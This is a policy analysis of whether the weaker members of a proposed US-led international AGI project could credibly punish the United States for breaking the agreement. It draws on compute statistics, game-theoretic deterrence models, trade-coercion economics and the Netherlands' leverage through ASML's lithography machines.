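# Whether weaker partners can credibly punish the leading compute power in an AGI coalition

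## Who holds the computing power in a joint AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any job a person can. The organisations closest to building it are mostly American companies. Several researchers have proposed that the United States and allied democracies instead build it together, in one project that their governments fund and oversee. An AGI coalition is a group of states that agree to do this under shared rules. Advocates hope that a coalition would prevent any single country from controlling the result, and that pooling money and chips would put the partners far enough ahead of any rival to slow down when the work became dangerous.

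No police force enforces treaties between states, so if one member breaks the agreement, the others have to punish it themselves or let the breach stand. In an AGI coalition, the member best placed to profit from a breach is also the hardest to punish. Training an advanced AI system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a state that already has most of them can carry on alone, while a country like New Zealand could not. The United States is the leading member, meaning the one with the most computing power, in every current proposal that includes it. The others are the weaker members, though some of them are rich and technically advanced.

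Defection means breaking the agreement for one's own gain. If the joint project succeeded in an American data centre, the US government could seize the data centre, shut out the foreign staff and keep the system. It could also keep attending the project's meetings while secretly paying an American company to train a more powerful system on chips the project does not control. A seizure would be obvious within hours, but by then the United States would already have AGI. Partners might never discover a secret project, but if they discovered it early, they might still have months to act.

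Punishment is anything the weaker members do after a breach to make the United States worse off than if it had kept the agreement. They might stop shipping chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI companies or call their researchers home. The threat deters only if Washington believes the partners would carry it out.

### Forethought's Intelsat-style project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out an unusually concrete design for such a coalition, including a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought, a research organisation, published it as work in progress, and the author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is based on Intelsat, which the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The paper uses a demanding definition of AGI as a system, or collection of systems,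 that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share secret intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip industry depends on their companies, which gives them what Forethought calls "hard power when it comes to AI development". Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Taiwan could invest later under the name "Chinese Taipei". All members would promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) unless the project approves and oversees the work,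 a rule that a secret national project would break.

Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

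Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision, which the weaker founders could not pass against the United States. All eight of them, together with every other shareholder, would hold only 48% of the votes. Any four of them could block the deployment of a model by refusing their consent, but they could lose this power because the draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote requirement and omits the required number of founders. If companies bought the whole 23% on sale, and their non-voting shares were excluded from the total, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could carry major decisions alone.

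The draft names no penalty for a member that breaks the treaty. Its only economic sanction, exclusion from all AI-related trade, applies to outside countries that refuse to stop training their own frontier models. Forethought instead proposes technical safeguards in case the United States defects, for example by taking over the data centres. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, and distribute the parts among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

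The notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the same text, suggest protecting the model weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method. The project would hide the decryption key as the constant term of a random polynomial and give each founder one point on the curve. With a threshold of six founders, the polynomial would have degree five. Any six points would determine the curve and reveal the key, but five would reveal nothing because they fit every possible key equally well. This protects a stored model very well but a running model less, because chips ordinarily need the decrypted weights in memory, and a government that seized the building while the model was running might get a working copy.

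The author concedes in a note that the US plausibly "wouldn't stand for" the kill switches, and offers a milder variant in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own share if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. Washington might find that easier to accept, but it would protect the partners less, because a partner that destroyed its own chips would leave the American ones running.

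Forethought lists several threats the weaker members could make. They could withhold chips and lithography machines, supply China instead, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets, build a rival "Airbus for AGI", or even launch cyberattacks and strikes on data centres. These threats are meant to bring the United States into the project, and Forethought argues that they might not need to be very credible, since the United States would give up so little by joining. That reasoning does not apply to a breach, because partners responding to a defection would be making a very large demand, that Washington hand back AGI or stop just short of it. Forethought also argues that governments that believed AGI was close would fear total disempowerment and might do things that now seem out of the question, and this argument applies better to a breach.

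### Ownership, location and use

How much the United States could do alone depends on its share of the world's AI computing power (compute). The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, with other chips converted to H100s by their peak speed. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American companies.

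The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimated these at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, as listed in its *Geopolitics of AI*. Google's one-quarter share implies a world stock of around 20 million, so the median would add about three percentage points to China's share, still leaving it far behind the United States.

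Figures for the weaker members are harder to find. Owners other than the hyperscalers and the Chinese companies held a little under a quarter of the total, and many of those are also American, including the cloud company CoreWeave. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. Epoch AI reports that these made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies rather than governments seem to own most of the resulting hardware.

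American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so chips owned by American companies are not all in the United States. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips are located. It estimated that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% or so includes compute in the Gulf states and South-East Asia, so the eight weaker founders in Forethought's plan must have less than 18% on their soil. In an earlier count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and described Germany, Japan and France as marginal. Forethought's even split of the project's compute would therefore place a considerably larger share outside the United States than companies do now.

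OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, use large amounts of compute but rent nearly all of it from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute each developer used in December 2025, ranging from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's AI laboratory in between. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30% of the world stock.

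The three measures matter for different kinds of defection. Location matters most for a seizure, because the state where a data centre is located can send in officers or cut the power. Ownership matters more for a secret national project, because American companies are subject to American law and their government can press them for capacity. Use indicates who has the best models and the people who know how to train them. The United States leads on all three. It also has much compute that no frontier developer is using. Google's fleet alone was nearly three times the size of the one OpenAI used. Most of that capacity serves paying customers, and Washington would have to rent or commandeer it. But a joint project that included only the frontier laboratories would leave it outside the partners' control.

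These figures date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If that rate is steady, about 60% of all AI compute is less than a year old. The American lead therefore depends on a continuous supply of new chips, which is already tight. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, described chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute that new factories would take years to relieve. A leading member cut off from new chips would keep those it had already installed, which might be enough to reach AGI if it were only months away.

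AI talent appears to follow chips, though it is harder to count. Dan Wang argued in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that American laboratories attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including many from China, because they pay more, have far more compute and already employ other talented researchers. This adds to the American lead, but it also means that part of the workforce is made up of foreign citizens. Forethought lists access to other countries' researchers as one reason for the United States to join a coalition, because those researchers might grow nervous about helping to build AGI for one dominant country.

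### How an AI chip is made, and where

The weaker members can best counter this imbalance through their role in making the chips. American companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design most of them, largely with American software. Factories use light to print the designs onto thin silicon discs called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells and which contain German optics; deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print the coarser layers. Japan supplies many of the chemicals, the blank wafers and some of the other tools, and American firms make much of the equipment for etching, coating and inspection. TSMC of Taiwan prints the processors for the leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and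 supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS, and the finished chips go into servers in data centres, most of which are American. China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

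A step in the supply chain is a chokepoint when few suppliers control it and buyers cannot soon replace them. A chokepoint may give the supplier's government leverage, meaning the ability to change another state's decision through what it could withhold. This leverage is uncertain because the suppliers are companies, which their governments may not control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where it produces. Swiss companies occupy nine positions in the report's map of the supply chain, but production and operations on Swiss territory account for only one. The report notes that neither connection is enough to establish that a government controls the activity.

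Forethought's chosen founders include the countries that supply the lithography machines, most of the memory and many of the materials, but not Taiwan, whose government has the most direct control over TSMC's factories. To stop the supply of finished AI processors, the eight weaker founders would have to persuade Taiwan, which depends on American help for its defence, to stop it, or cut off what the factories need and wait for output to fall.

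## When a threat from weaker members is credible

A threat to stop chip shipments or close a market can fail because it would hurt the United States too little, or because Washington does not believe anyone would carry it out. A partner can have either problem without the other. For example, it might control something the United States badly needs but never dare to withhold it.

### Two tests

The deterrence test applies to the leading member before it defects. Let G be its gain from defecting, L the loss that the weaker members' punishment would inflict, and q the chance, as Washington sees it, that they would carry the punishment out. Defection does not pay if

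q × L > G

The credibility test applies to the weaker members after a defection, when they have to decide what to do about it. B is what punishment can still achieve for them at that point, C is the trade they lose by punishing, and R is the counter-punishment, the harm that the leading member does to them in return. Punishing is worthwhile if

B > C + R

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would gain 100 by defecting and lose 150 if punished. Then q must exceed two-thirds to deter it. If Washington put q at one-half, it would expect to lose only 75 from punishment and would defect. Now suppose that punishing the United States would gain the weaker members 40, but that they would lose 25 in trade and another 30 from the American response. They would lose 55 to gain 40, so they would let the breach stand. Washington can work this out and would put q close to zero, so the loss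 of 150 would not deter it. If the weaker members would lose only 10 from the American response, they would lose 35 in total to gain 40, and their threat would be credible.

In this example, the partners' threat is credible only if R, their loss from Washington's response, is below 15. Washington could defeat the threat by preparing a slightly more damaging response, even if it remained just as dependent on its partners' goods. But that response is also a threat, and it has to be credible by the same test. American companies would lose sales, so Washington would have to expect something in return, such as a resumption of shipments. A state has escalation dominance if it would come out ahead at every further step of such a conflict, so that its opponent gains nothing by escalating.

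Governments do not know each other's numbers exactly, so q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If punishing would cost the partners 35, and Washington thought B equally likely to be 30, 40, 50 or 60, it would put q at three-quarters and expect to lose 112.5 by defecting, which would be just enough to deter it.

B is probably the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and it depends on when the partners find out. If they discovered a secret national project early, they might be able to stop it by cutting off its chips, and B could be very large. If the United States had already seized a finished AGI, an embargo would not remove the system, but punishment might still win the partners a share in its use or show other countries that the partners keep their word. The harm to the United States, L, does not appear in the credibility test and matters there only if it helps bring about one of these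 results.

The defector can also offer its partners something in return for not punishing it. In the version of the example that passes the credibility test, punishing leaves them only 5 better off than not punishing. An offer of access to the new system worth 6 to them would therefore be enough to dissuade them, provided they trusted it.

### Making a costly threat believable

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished between announcing something one would want to do anyway and threatening something one would rather not do when the time came. An announcement only informs the other side, but a threat of that kind needs a commitment, an arrangement that makes it hard to back down. If the weaker members would want to carry out their threat when the time came, they only have to make sure Washington knows it. Otherwise, they need a commitment.

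A threat may be believable even if carrying it out would badly hurt the person making it. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that this harm need not matter much if the other side believes the threat. His example is a pedestrian who crosses a busy street against the lights. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but the driver stops. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) rejects the common argument that a credible threat must hurt the target more than the threatener. The two tests are consistent with his view, because neither compares L with C + R. Partners who would lose 55 to inflict a loss of 30 could still deter a defection worth 20 if punishing it were worth 60 to them.

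Slantchev lists three ways to gain credibility: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The weaker members could reduce their freedom by passing laws that automatically suspend export licences when inspectors report a breach, so that their parliaments would have to vote to keep trading. They could change their payoffs by agreeing among themselves on a penalty, K, for any member that fails to punish. The credibility test would then be B + K > C + R, and in the failing version of the example any penalty above 15 would make the threat credible. But parliaments can repeal laws, and members that had all decided to back down would have no reason to collect penalties from each other.

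A subtler method is to threaten a risk of harm that the threatener does not fully control. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes this in a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". Such a threat can reduce the threatener's expected loss. In the illustrative case, a 70% chance of punishment is enough to deter. If the partners started a process that would end in an embargo with that probability, their expected net loss would be 10.5 instead of 15. However, it is difficult to find a process that they could not halt once it began to look dangerous to them.

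Partners must also assure Washington that it won't be punished if it keeps the agreement. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling noted that "one more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that stopping will keep them safe. Washington might suspect that its partners would restrict supplies anyway, perhaps in a quarrel about tariffs or over trade with China. If r is the chance of being punished despite keeping the agreement, the deterrence test becomes (q − r) × L > G. With q at 0.9 and r at 0.3, a threatened loss of 150 deters only defections worth less than 90, so it would not stop one worth 100. Partners that use their chokepoints in every dispute therefore weaken their threat to punish defection.

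Schelling used the term compellence for threats meant to make someone act, as opposed to deterrence, which is meant to stop them from acting. Once the United States had defected, its partners would have to compel it to change course. They would need Washington to give something up in public, and they would have to set a deadline, because otherwise it could just continue. A leading member could also defect in small steps, which Schelling discussed as "salami tactics." It might delay one inspection, then divert a few chips to a national laboratory, then restrict foreign staff, with no single step serious enough to justify an embargo. This is a particular problem for partners whose only punishment is a very large one.

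### When the defector may become immune

Most of the punishments open to the weaker members would impose their losses over years, which a repeated version of the deterrence test takes into account. Suppose the defector gains g once, at the start, and its partners can then impose a loss of l in every following period. The discount factor, d, is the value today of one unit in the next period. In each period there is a chance p that the defector becomes permanently immune to punishment.

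The partners can impose the loss in the first period with probability 1 − p, in the second with probability (1 − p)², and so on. Each later loss also counts for less by a further factor of d. Adding up the series shows that the threat deters only if

g < l × d(1 − p) / (1 − d(1 − p))

If d is 0.9 and immunity is impossible, a lasting punishment is worth nine times its loss per period. The multiple falls to 4.3 if p is 0.1, to 2.1 if p is 0.25, and to about 0.8 if p is 0.5. With p at 0.5, a punishment that imposed a loss of 100 a year on the United States could not deter it from an action that brought a one-time gain of 85.

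In ordinary trade disputes p is close to zero, because a country that needs foreign customers this year will usually need them next year. AGI could raise p, because a sufficiently capable system might design substitutes for foreign machines and materials, or make its owner so rich or militarily strong that it no longer cared about an embargo. Nobody knows how likely this is, but only Washington's estimate matters for deterrence. A US government that believed its project was six months from success would be much harder to deter than one that thought AGI was decades away, even if both faced the same embargo.

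Late detection weakens the threat similarly. If the partners discovered a secret project two periods late, the multiple at p = 0.25 would drop from 2.1 to about 0.95, because the defector might already be immune and distant losses count for less. Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, includes both effects in the discount factor of his own model, which combines the chance that the game continues with the time governments take to observe a breach and respond. He adds that trade policy often responds slowly, so one should not assume a discount factor very close to one.

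Immunity may also be the prize itself. Suppose the defector gains nothing at the start but receives V when it becomes immune. The expected prize, discounted in the same way, is V × dp / (1 − d(1 − p)). The discount factor cancels when this is compared with the expected punishment, so the threat deters only if l exceeds V × p/(1 − p). The loss per period must be more than a ninth of the whole prize at p = 0.1, and more than the whole prize at p = 0.5. This is the main reason results about trade agreements do not carry over easily to AGI. In the usual models, time helps the punishers because losses accumulate, but here the defector is more likely to have become immune with each period.

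### Third parties and linked threats

A country that the United States cheated might be unable to retaliate. New Zealand, for example, supplies nothing important to the chip industry, so it would depend on the Netherlands or South Korea to punish the United States on its behalf. Maggi shows when such help makes a difference.

Maggi's model has three countries that repeatedly choose tariffs on each other's goods. The more powerful country in any pair is the one that would lose less from a tariff war between them, or would even gain from it. Maggi compares two ways of enforcing low tariffs. Under bilateral enforcement, only the victim of a breach retaliates, while under multilateral enforcement, both of the other countries raise their tariffs against the offender.

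If power is equal in every pair of countries, adding third-party punishment does not sustain lower tariffs than bilateral punishment. A country that expects both partners to punish it for any breach may as well cheat them both, which doubles its gain as well as its loss. If power is unequal, multilateral punishment does sustain lower tariffs. Maggi gives the extreme case in which country A buys from B, B buys from C, and C buys from A. If A puts a tariff on B's goods, B cannot retaliate because it imports nothing from A. C can, because it buys A's goods, and the prospect deters A. In Maggi's model, third parties need to punish only breaches by the strong against the weak, and making the punishment harsher than a certain level brings no further benefit.

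Maggi's model supports the idea that the weaker members should punish jointly, but its threats are more credible than most of those in an AGI coalition. A large importer can gain from a moderate tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there. Members in the model punish by returning to the tariffs that would suit them best without an agreement, so none of them has a reason to hold back. Closing a market to American AI services might work in a similar way if local firms could fill the gap. The argument applies less well to withholding chipmaking machines, because a company that stops shipping its best product to its best customer loses the revenue.

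Maggi's three countries are also strong towards one neighbour and weak towards the other, so each sometimes needs help. The United States would have less reason to support joint punishment if it were the most likely target. In an extension, Maggi allows one country to be stronger than all the others but assumes that the lead can change hands. Today's leader then accepts joint enforcement partly because it may need protection later, as Britain did after dominating world trade. Joint enforcement brings smaller benefits when the lead is more stable. An American government that expected AGI to make its lead permanent would see little value in protecting weaker countries.

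Maggi also finds that payments between countries cannot fully replace joint punishment, because a payment large enough to make up for unequal power would be too tempting to withhold. The same objection applies to an American promise to share the profits of AGI. In another result, a government's refusal to cooperate with an investigation need not weaken enforcement, because the others can treat the refusal as a breach and punish it. This holds only if everyone can see the refusal and refusing brings no benefit except hiding a breach. Turning inspectors away from a known data centre would be visible, but a government might do it for other reasons, such as protecting military secrets. The rule would not cover an undeclared data centre, because nobody would know to ask for an inspection.

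Linking several issues can partly substitute for bringing in third parties. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models firms that buy inputs on credit and can refuse to pay. A firm pays if the one-off gain from cheating is smaller than the discounted value of continued supply. As an illustration, suppose that cheating one supplier would gain the firm 10 and cost it 8 in future business, while cheating a second would gain it 5 and cost it 12. If each supplier retaliates only for itself, the firm cheats only the first. If both cut it off whenever it cheats either, and the losses simply add up, it must compare a total gain of 15 with a total loss of 20, so it pays both. The paper calls this a joint threat, and its main result is that a dominant country gains power by coordinating as many joint threats as it can.

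An AGI coalition could make joint threats by linking a breach of the AI agreement to military bases, data flows or market access. But Clayton and colleagues assume that only one country, the hegemon, can coordinate such threats. They also assume that its targets are firms too small to affect world prices, that everybody has full information, and that the hegemon can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. A coalition trying to punish the United States would reverse nearly all of these assumptions, because its target would be the hegemon, which is large enough to move prices and could make joint threats of its own. The countries punishing it would first have to agree with each other and then get private companies to comply.

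These would also be threats between allies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments use sanctions most readily against adversaries but win more concessions from allies. He reasoned that governments consider future conflicts. A government facing an adversary will accept some loss if the other side loses more, but the adversary is reluctant to give in because a concession might weaken it in the next dispute and encourage further demands. Between allies, the threatener is less willing to accept a loss, and the target finds it safer to concede.

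During a run on the pound in the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to stop supporting the currency, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) uses the case to show that a threat to withhold aid works best when the target has no other source of aid. However, in this case the stronger ally coerced the weaker one, which is easier than the reverse.

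Drezner's argument implies that before a breach, the weaker members of an AGI coalition would be reluctant to threaten an ally they rely on for defence, and Washington would know it. A flagrant breach might make the allies more like rivals. The partners would then be more willing to suffer in order to hurt the United States, which would make punishment more likely. But Washington would be less willing to give in, especially because it would be giving up the most useful possible asset in a future conflict. The partners would therefore do best to make their demands while both sides still expected to remain friends.

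### Why a supplier's share matters so much

The size of L depends on how badly the target needs what its partners withhold. The classic account is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Germany used trade to gain leverage over its neighbours between the wars. Hirschman pointed out that both sides benefit from trade but need not benefit equally. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), this inequality creates power, because the country that would lose less from a break can make demands by threatening one. Hirschman advised small countries not to let any great power take too large a share of their trade. According to Aggarwal and Reddie (2025), in *New economic statecraft and global technology conflicts*, the second Trump administration has taken seriously his observation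 that unequal trade dependence gives states a means of coercion.

In overall trade, most of the weaker members depend on the United States more than it depends on any one of them, but the reverse can be true for particular goods. *International Power* (2025) partly captures this by measuring a country's leverage as the share of the target's imports that it supplies, averaged across sectors, with more weight on sectors where buyers find it harder to switch suppliers. Because the target can retaliate, the relevant quantity is the difference between the two countries' leverage. In the notation of the two tests, a partner's hold over chipmaking machines raises L, while American leverage over the rest of the partner's economy raises R.

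A supplier's leverage rises much faster than its market share. The standard constant-elasticity model, which economists often use for trade, shows why. In this model a buyer divides its spending among suppliers whose products are imperfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily it switches between them. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to another's, the quantity bought from it falls by about s% relative to the other. If suppliers that account for a share w of the buyer's spending all stop selling, the cost of obtaining the same amount of the input is multiplied by

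(1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this formula as the building block of its measure of economic power. The formula comes from the price index for the whole group of suppliers. Raised to the power 1 − s, the index is a sum in which each supplier's term is proportional to its share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share of w leave, a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains, and raising that fraction to the power 1/(1 − s) gives the ratio of the new cost to the old.

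The table shows this increase for three elasticities. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for traded goods and 1.78 for financial services, and 3 is an illustrative value.

| Share of spending cut off | Cost multiple, s = 6 | Cost multiple, s = 3 | Cost multiple, s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 19 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 4.5 | 47 |
| 99% | 2.5 | 10 | 370 |

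The last supplier to join a boycott is therefore unusually important. Suppose two countries each supply 45% of an input, a third supplies the remaining 10%, and s is 3. If one of the large suppliers stops selling, the input costs 35% more. If both stop, it costs more than three times as much as before. The third country could then make production almost impossible by joining the boycott, or make very large profits by continuing to sell.

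The steep rise also means that a small alternative can destroy much of a supplier's leverage. With s at 3, if a group's share fell from 99% to 90%, its boycott would raise the buyer's cost to about 3 times the normal price instead of 10. Clayton and colleagues use this to explain why Western financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect on Russia after 2022. Russia had been developing its own payment system since 2014 and had connected to Chinese ones, which gave it enough of an alternative to reduce the harm. A leading member that was planning to defect, or merely disliked being vulnerable, could prepare in the same way by subsidising American suppliers and building up stocks. The partners would have to watch for such preparations long before any breach.

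Some inputs have no substitute. As s falls towards 1, the exponent in the formula grows without limit, so losing even a small supplier becomes extremely expensive. If s is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies, because the buyer cannot produce anything without the missing input. The cost is also infinite at any elasticity if w is 100%, and ASML's monopoly on EUV machines comes close to this. The price of such an input is a poor measure of its importance. The United States would lose the value of all the chips that its suppliers could no longer make, which could be many times what anyone pays ASML. Clayton and colleagues consider the same machines from the target's side and note that withholding them from China works only to the extent that China cannot buy or make a close substitute.

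Withholding even an indispensable input may take a long time to do damage. The calculations in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* are for the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases as well as they can. For most goods, an embargo does the most damage at the start and less as buyers adapt. An embargo on chipmaking machines would do little damage at first, because factories could keep using the ones they already have, and more as those machines wore out or new factories went without them. A two-period delay in the damage reduces its deterrent effect by the same proportion as a two-period delay in detection. A threat to withhold the most irreplaceable machine in the industry might therefore deter less than a threat to withhold a cheaper input that factories use up every week.

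Clayton and colleagues also estimate how much power the United States would have if it acted with an "American Coalition" that includes the euro area, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and Canada. They assume that these countries would let the United States include their exports in its threats, and that only the United States or China can decide to cut anyone off. They therefore treat the weaker members' chokepoints as a source of American power. This reasonably describes how Washington has often used its allies in controls against China, but an AGI coalition that wanted to restrain the United States would have to depart from that pattern.

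### A prize that might also be a disaster

No punishment can deter a defection if G is larger than L, because q cannot exceed 1. This is rarely a problem in trade agreements, where a breach might win a few billion dollars for a favoured industry. If a government expected AGI to bring it lasting economic and military supremacy, perhaps no embargo would be large enough to outweigh the gain.

Fear of losing control of the technology could have the opposite effect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field, or to pause. It values a safe win at 1 and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. In the model, a catastrophe harms both states and can be much worse than losing the race. A state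 that was sure to win the race would therefore expect 0.85 from racing, minus 0.15 times the harm from a catastrophe. Racing would be worse than getting nothing if a catastrophe were more than about 5.7 times as bad as a safe win was good.

This model has only two players and no punishment, so it does not settle what an AGI coalition could enforce. But it suggests how two of the quantities in the tests might change. If the United States took the danger seriously, G would be smaller and might be negative, in which case the United States would keep the agreement without any threat. If the partners took it seriously, B would be larger, because stopping a reckless project might save their own citizens' lives. They might then accept trade losses that would make no sense in a dispute over market share.

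These effects depend on each government's beliefs, and the worst combination for the coalition would be frightened partners and a confident leading member. The partners would mean their threats, but Washington would still see a large prize. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level, and an embargo could make them so by slowing the United States while China caught up. The United States might respond by spending less time on safety and using the chips it already had to finish as soon as possible. Punishment would then make the disaster more likely, and B would be negative.

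## Withholding lithography machines

If any weaker member could punish the United States alone, it would probably be the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a post previewing a longer paper, therefore treats ASML as a "most likely" case. If even this monopoly gives the Dutch government little leverage, lesser chokepoints will probably give less. The post's author, Dylan (no surname given), is a Kennedy Scholar at Harvard who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute.

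### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine shines light onto a silicon wafer through a patterned plate called a mask, or reflects it off one. A chemical coating on the wafer hardens or softens where the light lands. The factory washes away the soft parts, etches the surface underneath, strips off the remaining coating and starts on the next layer. The width of the smallest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

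k × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor k depends on the factory's process and is rarely below 0.3. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold water between the lens and the wafer. They use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometres wide. A factory can print finer patterns with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, but every extra exposure adds cost and error. Dylan puts the limit of immersion DUV at the 7-nanometre generation of chips (a name that no longer matches any measured length), with EUV used from the 5-nanometre generation onwards.

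EUV light is difficult to produce. Inside the machine, a laser hits each of 50,000 droplets of molten tin twice every second. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second heats it to about 220,000°C, which makes it emit the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors made of layers a few nanometres thick. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% is left after ten reflections.

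ASML buys the mirrors for its EUV machines from Zeiss, a German company that has no competitor in this product. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source around it. Each source has more than 450,000 components, and ASML had 5,100 suppliers in total in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Either Germany or the United States could therefore stop the production of new EUV machines, even if the Dutch wanted it to continue.

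Dylan attributes ASML's monopoly to engineering, well-chosen acquisitions and some luck. Congress cut the US Energy Department's funding for EUV research in 1996, and Intel set up a consortium to continue the work. ASML and Zeiss started their own consortium in 1998, and the two consortia merged a year later. The Japanese lithography companies Nikon and Canon stayed outside because of trade tensions between Washington and Tokyo. ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It still makes EUV machines under a licence from the Energy Department. A newcomer would have to repeat research that cost tens of billions of dollars, and would need engineers with years of experience running the machines.

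### New machines, servicing and upgrades

The Netherlands could withhold new machines, the parts and servicing that keep installed machines running, or the upgrades that make them faster and more precise. Each measure would reduce chip output, but after very different delays. The estimates are rough and based on how chip factories work, because nobody has imposed such an embargo on the leading chipmakers.

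A chipmaker needs about half a year to install an EUV machine and prepare it for production, and a wafer then spends about three months in the factory. A ban on new machines would therefore take about nine months to affect output, or longer if the chipmaker had some in storage. Even then, it would only stop output from growing. A company with 100 machines that planned to add 20 in the coming year would still have 100 after a year without deliveries, so its output would be 17% below plan but no lower than before.

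Cutting off parts and servicing would probably have an effect within weeks or a few months, depending on the customer's stock of parts. ASML stations engineers at its customers' factories, and some of their work, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, can be learned only by doing it. If 5% of the working machines broke down each month and nobody could repair them, 74 of every 100 would still be working after six months and 54 after a year. The chipmaker could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines. ASML can reportedly also disable TSMC's EUV machines remotely, a precaution against a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and doing so would cut output at once.

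Withholding upgrades would take the longest to have an effect, perhaps a year or more, because the machines would keep working as before. But it would also be cheap and easy to reverse, which makes it a more plausible response to a small breach, such as a delayed inspection, than a full embargo.

Total chip output is also an imperfect guide to the effect on AI. Apple's phone processors and Nvidia's AI chips both depend on ASML's machines. If AI chips used a quarter of TSMC's advanced capacity, TSMC could lose a quarter of its machines and still make every AI chip by cutting other production by a third. American AI companies could outbid most other buyers, so they would probably be the last to run short.

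A ban on new machines would be nearly useless against a US government that expected to have AGI within a year, but it could do great damage to a project that needed several more generations of chips. To get quick results, the partners would also need to stop servicing existing machines. This would be harder to enforce because many of ASML's engineers and parts are already in the countries where the machines run, including the United States.

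### The customers an embargo would hit

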